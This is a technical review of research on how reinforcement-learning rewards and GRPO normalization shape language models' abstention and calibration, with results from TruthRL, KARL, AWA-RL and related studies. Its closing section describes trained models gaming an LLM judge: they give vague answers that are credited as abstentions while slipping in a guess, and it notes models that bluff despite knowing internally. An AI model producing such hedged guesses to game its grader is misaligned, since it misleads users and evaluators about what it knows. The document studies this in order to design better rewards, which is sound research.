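When all eight responses in a GRPO group are abstentions, a verifier gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero. A reward model instead scores them slightly differently depending on their wording. GRPO then divides these small differences by their own small standard deviation, which makes the advantages about as large as those in a group whose rewards differ widely.

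Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* by treating each score as a response's true quality plus random noise. The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. If the responses are about equally good, nearly all the variance is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise up to a standard deviation of 1.

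For example, the scores of the three responses in the table above have a standard deviation of 0.42. Suppose a second group contains equally good responses whose scores differ only through noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With mean-centering alone, the typical advantage in the second group is about an eighth of that in the first. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the typical advantages equal, so the noise in the second group affects the model as much as the score differences in the first.

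Unlike random noise, a consistent bias doesn't average out over many groups. The division magnifies a slight preference for confident wording, as it did the 0.01 style bonus in the earlier example, and so gives the model a strong incentive to stop hedging.

Li and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, using a learned reward model and eight responses per prompt. They did this with ordinary GRPO and with Darling, their own method, which also rewards responses for being different from one another. They compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge chooses between responses to general instructions, and on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

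| Method | AlpacaEval win rate, with division | Without | Creative-writing win rate, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Darling | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved three of the four results and made both methods' responses more varied. It made little difference on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, which have no such noise. This fits the explanation, but removing the division also changes the size of the updates, which could account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues measured quality and variety, so it is still untested whether the same change makes a preference-trained model more willing to hedge or abstain.

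## What training for correctness alone does to abstention and calibration

Training on right-or-wrong rewards makes models less willing to abstain on questions that have no answer. Its effect on calibration is less clear. Calibration error, as usually measured, tends to fall, but often only because the model gets more questions right. Some studies find that the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are wrong after training.

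### Four measures and their gaps

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, and 40 of them have no answer. It abstains on 20 of those 40 and on 10 of the other 60. Of the 70 answers it gives, 45 are right and 25 are wrong.

The abstention rate is the share of questions on which the model abstains, here 30%. It doesn't show whether the model abstained on the right questions.

Abstention F1 combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains (in the example, 20 of 40, or 50%). Precision is the share of its abstentions that are justified (20 of 30, or 67%). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.57 in the example. A model that abstained on all 100 questions would also score 0.57, so F1 can't distinguish a useful model from one that never answers.

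The error rate among answered questions is 25 out of 70, or 36%. A model could reduce this rate to zero by answering only a single easy question, so the rate means little without the coverage.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0, although its confidence can't pick out a single error. ECE can also fall just because an overconfident model gets more questions right, so many studies add the ranking measure used earlier, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance level).

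The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. They may use a number written in the model's answer, the probability the model assigns to its own tokens, or how often its answers agree across several samples. Training can move these measures in different directions.

### Unanswerable math problems

The most direct evidence on abstention comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on competition math with PPO and a right-or-wrong reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary condition.

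All four models abstained less after training. For example, training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%.

A second set of runs replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. On those problems, only abstaining earned the reward. The table shows how often the trained models abstained on unanswerable questions.

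| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The loss in accuracy was small on most sets of answerable math problems. The largest drop was 3 to 10 percentage points, on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

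The smallest model barely learned to abstain on math until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data, possibly because of saturation.

The factual results are harder to interpret. The factual questions that Shi and colleagues used were all unanswerable, so they measured the recall of abstention but not its precision. A model that abstains on 99% of these questions after training only on math may have learned to recognize them, or it may now decline most factual questions.

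Their reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain on a problem that is merely hard. If the model estimates that a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, abstaining earns u on average, and answering earns an average equal to the probability of being right. When a problem clearly has an answer, u is 0, so abstaining earns nothing, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Two of the researchers checked 300 of the training problems that o3-mini had rewritten to be unanswerable and found that about 87% of them were, so some of the training rewarded abstaining on problems with a solution.

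### Reasoning models on AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some leave out necessary context, and some have no known answer. It counts a response as an abstention if it avoids a definitive answer, which includes caveats and partial answers as well as a plain "I don't know." A language model made these judgments and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

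AbstentionBench is best known for finding that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average. The finding comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Developers trained both reasoning models to imitate worked solutions from other reasoning models, without reinforcement learning, so the 24% figure shows the effect of that imitation and is little evidence about the effect of the reward.

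A better test uses Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage uses PPO with verifiable rewards, on math problems and instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention recall fell during this stage in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Recall had risen during the earlier stages on most kinds of question.

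In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found a large difference in how often models declined to answer two sets of factual questions before any reinforcement learning on reasoning.

| Model size | Chat model | After imitating reasoning | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Reinforcement learning changed little here, but the models had almost stopped abstaining before it began. The first two columns aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, because the imitation-trained models started from the pretrained model, not the chat model. Training that the reasoning models never had may have taught the chat models to abstain.

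More reasoning at test time doesn't seem to improve abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Its reasoning often included uncertainty that was missing from the final answer.

### Calibration before and after training

Studies of calibration disagree more. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B on math with GRPO and measured its confidence in two ways. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) trained the same model on common-sense questions. *C2GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on math. Zeng and colleagues compared two of the imitation-trained reasoning models with versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement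 learning, and tested them on graduate-level exam questions. The table lists the studies in this order, with results before and after training.

| Model and test | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | Probability of the response | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | Stated number | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
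| Qwen3-8B, common sense | Probability of the answer token | 80.5% → 83.8% | 0.168 → 0.148 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, math | Average token probability | 34.3% → 42.8% | 0.575 → 0.501 | Not reported |
| 14B reasoning model, exams | Stated number | 40.7% → 41.4% | 0.386 → 0.378 | 0.633 → 0.627 |
| 32B reasoning model, exams | Stated number | 48.1% → 50.4% | 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.659 → 0.665 |

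Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every row. But if a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. A gain in accuracy with no change in average confidence then lowers ECE by the same amount. In the first four rows, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, which suggests that average confidence went up. Only the 32B model's ECE clearly fell by more than its accuracy rose.

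On AIME competition problems, that model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3% after reinforcement learning, but its ECE improved from 0.240 to 0.183. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.813 to 0.928. Greater accuracy can't explain these improvements, so training for correctness doesn't always make stated confidence less reliable.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) similarly reports that six reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. The paper attributes this to the models revising their confidence as they reason. Because it compares finished models, it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of their training.

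*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* draws the opposite conclusion from a measure that covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was the probability of the response, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when it was the model's stated confidence. Under the paper's formula, the measure could never exceed the ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The reported values probably average over only the answers in overconfident bins, and such an average can rise even if fewer answers are overconfident.

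The scores in the ranking column are stronger evidence of harm in that study because they fell for both kinds of confidence. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Answer tokens that are always confident

Yaldiz and colleagues also explain why GRPO left confidence so high. They used the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. Before training, they sampled 64 responses to each question from three sizes of Qwen3. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, this probability was above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

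Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no cautious responses to make more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise argues that a model in training learns only from the stated confidence values it samples.

A second experiment replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token's probability seems to reflect what the reasoning concluded, not how likely that conclusion is to be right. Much of the measured overconfidence may therefore come from measuring confidence at the wrong token.

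Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to give the correct label directly, calibrated this token much better than GRPO did. On common-sense questions, it lowered the 8B model's ECE from 0.168 to 0.060, compared with 0.148 for GRPO, but improved accuracy less.

Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy is to keep GRPO for the reasoning and train the answer token separately. The training target is a probability of 1 for the model's answer if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. Compared with plain GRPO, this lowered ECE by 3 to 8 percentage points across four datasets and three model sizes (they summarize the reduction as up to 9), usually with little loss of accuracy.

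These targets still encourage overconfidence. If the chosen answer has probability q of being correct, its average target with K options is q + (1 − q)/K. For a two-way choice with q = 0.6, that is 0.8, so a model that fit the targets perfectly would overstate its chance of being correct by 20 percentage points.

### Algorithms with and without the division

The C2GSPG experiments compare GRPO with GPG, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. On math, the two had nearly identical calibration error (an ECE of 0.501 for GRPO and 0.498 for GPG) and accuracy (42.8% and 43.0%).

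On logic puzzles, GPG looked much better, with an ECE of 0.363 against 0.497 and an accuracy of 52.6% against 38.1%. But GPG's accuracy had a standard deviation of 22.7 points over five trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPG also omits ratio clipping and averages over tokens differently, so even a reliable difference wouldn't isolate the effect of the division.

C2GSPG drops the division and adds a term that pushes the average token probability toward 1 for right answers and toward 0 for wrong ones. It reached 79.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.126 on the logic puzzles. On math, its ECE was only slightly better than GRPO's, at between 0.464 and 0.491 depending on the weight of the added term. The highest weight gave the best calibration, but accuracy was about one point lower than with the lowest weight.

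### What deployed models show

Developers and testing firms publish abstention and error rates for finished models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, scores models on a scale equivalent to the three-way reward at λ = 1. At its launch that November, only three leading models scored above zero. OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of the work by Kalai and colleagues gives SimpleQA figures for two of OpenAI's smaller models.

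| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answered | Average reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | AA-Omniscience | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 (high) | AA-Omniscience | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −0.04 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −0.51 |

(AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and the share of the remaining questions that a model gets wrong. The other figures follow from those, with partly right answers counted as abstentions.)

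Grok 4 and GPT-5 are equally accurate on AA-Omniscience, but GPT-5 guesses more. Both models are now more than a year old, so these launch results are weak evidence about current ones.

The rates also depend on how the test is run. In the SimpleQA runs described earlier, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, compared with 52% in OpenAI's announcement. Of the questions it answered, it got a similar share wrong, 57% in those runs and 54% in the announcement.

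In OpenAI's models, more reinforcement learning on reasoning has not always meant less abstention. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains on half the questions and o4-mini on almost none, though both are reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues also describe an earlier OpenAI comparison in which the reasoning model o1 declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

We can't determine the effect of a baseline or a normalization step from any of these figures, because developers don't disclose the rewards, the algorithm, the KL penalty or the mixture of training questions, and all of them may change between two models. A larger λ, more unanswerable questions in training, or removing the standard deviation from the normalization could each raise the abstention rate. A different system prompt could also raise it. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning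 models just by describing in the prompt when to abstain.

### Reward, estimator or sharpening

Training for correctness could reduce abstention or harm calibration because the reward gives no credit for abstaining, because the algorithm distorts the reward, or because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer responses.

The reward is the best-supported explanation for the loss of abstention. Right-or-wrong grading never favors abstaining, whatever the algorithm. Abstention fell in both Tülu 3 and Shi and colleagues' models, even though both were trained with PPO, which doesn't divide by a group standard deviation. Shi and colleagues' models also started abstaining again when the training problems and their rewards changed but the algorithm stayed the same.

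The models don't seem to lose the underlying knowledge. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. Similarly, in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations before training could still recover the true answer after the model had learned to bluff.

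Under right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the threshold at 0, but it can change how quickly a model stops abstaining. In large groups, GRPO divides the push by √(hq(1 − hq)). For a model that answers 98% of the time (h = 0.98), this multiplies the push toward answering by about 3.4 on a question with q = 0.1, but only by 2 on one with q = 0.5. The division therefore amplifies the push to answer more on hard questions, where abstaining is most useful. None of these studies measured abstention with and without the division, so the practical size of this effect is unknown.

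Sharpening is mainly an explanation for overconfidence. Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 60% of samples, and that answer is right on 60% of such questions. If training makes the model give the same answer every time, agreement between samples rises to 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. During GRPO training in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

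The reward for correctness alone doesn't force a model to put all its probability on a single correct response, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The paper also offers a proof that training for correctness must end with a single response, but the proof shows only that such a solution is among the best ones.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a pretrained model should be well calibrated. If the model gave its main answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that answer's probability. Pretraining should therefore remove such errors when the model can easily detect them, but a reward for correct answers does not correct them in this way.

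One study measured calibration by sampling 50 responses per question from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered without reasoning first were nearly all well calibrated, while many chat models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated than the one trained on preferences. The preference-trained version didn't learn from right-or-wrong rewards, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about the effect of correctness training.

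A model that reasons before answering can't predict its own answer until it has worked through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school math. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples gave a different one. Sharpening would improve calibration in that case.

The chat format may also account for some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

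## Rewards that pay for abstaining

A reward that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer can greatly reduce a model's wrong answers, but it usually reduces right answers somewhat too. In the published runs, the outcome depended heavily on how often the model was right before training. At λ = 1, models that were right on more than half of the questions they answered kept answering most questions. Less accurate models abstained far more, and one eventually abstained on every question.

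### TruthRL

TruthRL trains with GRPO and the three-way reward at λ = 1. At this setting, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the threshold at 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers.

They divide the groups that contain abstentions into two kinds. "Pro-abstention" groups contain only abstentions and wrong answers, so every abstention gets a positive advantage. "Anti-abstention" groups also contain at least one right answer. Over training, the share of abstentions rose in the pro-abstention groups and fell in the others, so the model was learning to tell the two situations apart. (Some groups of the second kind still favor abstaining, as in the earlier example of a group of eight.)

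The table shows averages over the four question sets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered | Average reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% | −0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% | −0.42 |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% | 0.06 |

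Compared with right-or-wrong training, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 10 points and the rate of wrong answers by 58 points. With retrieved documents, the three-way reward raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%, while right-or-wrong training raised it to 52.2%.

The threshold did not transfer perfectly to other kinds of questions. When given no documents, the trained Qwen model was right on 74% of the CRAG questions it answered, but on only 40% of the MuSiQue questions it answered. MuSiQue questions require several steps, and the model would have scored higher on them by always abstaining.

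Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which are equivalent to λ = 1/3 and λ = 3. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Abstention reward | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward at λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 0.31 | −0.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 0.37 | −0.02 |
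| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 0.35 | 0.03 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but their main score is the average reward at λ = 1, which favors the model trained for that penalty. The last model is better for a developer who counts each error as minus three points, but its answers are only slightly more reliable, with 76% right compared with 74%.

### Labeling the questions a model can't answer

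A variant of TruthRL takes into account what the model knows when assigning rewards. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. During training, abstaining on an unknown question earned +1 and any other response earned −1.

These labels helped when added to a reward that only distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the four sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 38.3%, while accuracy dropped by about two points. Adding the labels to the three-way reward left wrong answers at about 19% and lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 42.1%.

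Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes. Dividing by the standard deviation offers a more specific explanation. On an unknown question, most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The label raises the gap between their rewards from 1 to 2, but the division cancels this increase, so the advantages stay the same. The label has an effect only if the model finds a right answer during training, and then it penalizes that answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, the label does affect groups of wrong answers and abstentions, because without it both get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

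### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues train a separate model for each λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. It uses Dr. GRPO, which preserves the intended threshold. Besides the math experiments described earlier, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth.

At λ = 0, the model was wrong on about 15% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. At λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned more than a general habit of abstaining.

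At λ = 10, the threshold is 0.91. About 80 steps into training, this model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. Someone who stopped the run at step 100 would probably have reported a collapse. The model could recover because it still answered 3% of the time, which is enough for about one in five groups of eight to contain an answer.

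The model trained at λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, for an average reward of 0. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored the λ = 10 model at λ = 20, and it earned 0.56 per puzzle, so abstaining on everything was not the best available behavior under that penalty. A developer who wanted to penalize errors at λ = 20 would therefore have done better to train at λ = 10.

The loss of right answers grows quickly with the penalty λ. On the math problems, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by about five percentage points and right answers by about one. At λ = 10, wrong answers were down nine percentage points from λ = 0, but right answers were down about 26, so the model lost about three right answers for every error it avoided. That is still worthwhile if each error is penalized ten points.

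Mohamadi and colleagues recover some of the lost answers by passing each question through the models in order, from λ = 10 down to λ = 0, and taking the first answer. On the math problems, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 samples from the λ = 0 model. They also tried asking the same model again whenever it abstained. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 puzzle model went from 77.5% to 92.5% right, but its wrong answers also rose to about 7%, since repeated attempts give a cautious model more chances to guess.

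### Small changes in the abstention reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used GRPO to train two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

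| Abstention reward | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row matches what Chow's rule predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at this threshold abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

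Jha and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to abstention rewards, but the models' starting accuracy explains the difference just as well. Before training, with the option to abstain, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 71%. The limit on λ that Bottman and Oblomkov propose, q/(1 − q), is therefore 0.92 for Granite and 2.4 for Qwen. Granite started to abstain heavily at λ = 1, just past its limit, and collapsed at 1.86. For Qwen, λ never reached the limit. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a jump from 7% to 78% is far too large for that.

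On open-ended math problems, Granite instead abstained too rarely. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of them, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained.

Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know," so that the algorithm would have some abstentions to learn from. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Without the fine-tuning step, it got 66% right and 34% wrong. At λ = 1/3, which matches the −0.5 reward, the average rewards are 0.26 with the step and 0.55 without it. The random labels made abstentions common enough to learn from, but they also taught the model to abstain on problems it could solve.

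Choosing the labels by difficulty didn't help either. When Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" as the label only for questions the model had got wrong, about 60% of the labels were abstentions, and the model ended up answering 21% of the math problems correctly.

### KARL and the abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *KARL* that λ = 1 doesn't guarantee stable training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, using GRPO with groups of eight. At every batch size they tried, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

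They call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Of the groups that affect how often the model abstains, these are the most common early in training, and they always reinforce abstaining.

Their alternative makes the reward depend on whether the group contains a right answer:

| Group | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
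| No right answer | (none) | +1 | −1 |

The groups that Gao and colleagues say cause the trap get exactly the same advantages as before, again because the division removes the size of the gap. The advantages change in the other groups, where abstaining now counts as a mistake.

This reward has no λ, but summing over the possible groups gives its threshold. For a model that nearly always answers, the reward favors answering with groups of eight when q is above about 0.22. The threshold rises to 0.26 when the model answers half the time and to 0.5 when it answers very rarely. The threshold also depends on group size, because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky success. For a model that nearly always answers, it is about 0.33 with groups of four and 0.15 with groups of 16. In the experiments, groups of four did produce the most cautious model, which abstained on 57% of the questions,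 compared with 41% for groups of eight. Increasing the group size to 16 made no further difference.

KARL also has two stages. In the first half of training, half of the questions use right-or-wrong rewards and the other half use the new reward, so that the model improves before it learns to be cautious. In the second half, all questions use the new reward. These are the results on Natural Questions:

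| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward at λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −0.17 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-way, λ = 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −0.22 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way, λ = 1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 0.07 | −0.03 |
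| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 0.02 | −0.46 |

KARL keeps more right answers than the fixed reward but also more wrong ones. In eight comparisons, covering two models and four question sets, KARL has the higher average reward in seven at λ = 1, but the fixed reward is ahead in six at λ = 3. Part of KARL's gain in accuracy therefore comes from a lower threshold for answering rather than from better identifying wrong answers.

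When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, so the final model answered every question and got 44.5% wrong. Without any right-or-wrong rewards, the model became too cautious and got only 36% right.

The difficulty of the training questions also matters. On a training set that the starting model got about 90% right, almost every group contained a right answer, so the reward almost never favored abstaining. The resulting model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. A training set that the starting model got only 10% right gave almost the same results as the standard training set.

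### AWA-RL: a different reward for each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents that search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, so the confidence threshold for answering is r and the equivalent λ is r/(1 − r). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward both directly and after fine-tuning it on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model.

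Without the fine-tuning, the model abstained 99.9% of the time even when the reward for abstaining was only r = 0.05. In theory, answering should have had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right.

Normalization can explain at least part of this. Zhang and colleagues normalize the reward within groups of 16, which magnifies the gap of 0.05 between an abstention and a wrong answer. Considering this reward alone, the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.16 for a model that nearly always answers, and to 0.5 for one that rarely does. (The agents also earned separate rewards for citing the right documents, so the actual threshold is uncertain.)

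Their own method, AWA-RL (for "abstention-aware"), sets a different r for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention gets the question right. If that share is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, a question with p = 0.5 has r = 0.13, while one with p = 0.1 has r = 0.37.

If the model's current success rate is p, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above 1 − p^γ. This threshold is p = 0.245 when γ = 0.2 and p = 0.5 when γ = 1. A fixed reward of 0.245 for abstaining would favor answering on the same questions as γ = 0.2. Adjusting the reward to the question therefore mainly changes the strength of the incentive rather than its direction, as in the method of Pan and colleagues.

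The method's other part adjusts r according to how often the model abstains. If the model abstains more often than the success rates imply it should, r falls for all questions and can become negative. Abstaining then earns less than a wrong answer, so groups that pushed the model toward abstaining start to push it the other way. This can stop the rise in abstention before it becomes universal, but it can't restore answering once every response in the model's groups is an abstention.

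| Starting model | Abstention reward | Right | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Not fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
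| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

Without fine-tuning, the model remained useful when trained with AWA-RL but collapsed into abstaining with a fixed reward. After fine-tuning, a fixed reward worked nearly as well as AWA-RL. At a similar abstention rate, the share of questions answered correctly was two points higher with AWA-RL at γ = 0.25 than with a fixed reward of 0.2. At λ = 1, AWA-RL with γ = 1 and the fixed reward of 0.6 both have an average reward of 0.30. Every comparison changes both the per-question reward and the thermostat, so it is unclear which one prevents the collapse. I suspect the thermostat, because the per-question adjustment leaves r well above 0.05 on most questions.

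Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data instead of rewarding abstention directly. When these made up 30% of the training questions, the version of the model without fine-tuning abstained on 52% of the test questions, while the fine-tuned version abstained on 2%.

### Vague answers that count as abstentions

All of these rewards need a way to recognize an abstention. Gao and colleagues found that having a language model judge sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining encouraged ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as right if it included the correct answer and as abstaining if it didn't.

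A vague response can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. On a question with q = 0.3 at λ = 9, a plain guess loses 6 points on average and an abstention earns 0. A vague response that includes the guess earns 1 point 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. That average is the same for every λ, so changing the penalty can't make honest abstention the better choice.

Gao and colleagues therefore check for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the judge. A guess that includes such a phrase then earns 0 even when it is right, but it also earns 0 when it is wrong, so a model can still make false claims without a penalty. In one of their examples, a model trained with the three-way reward predicted that a chicken population would grow, added that it didn't know the exact outcome, and was credited with abstaining.

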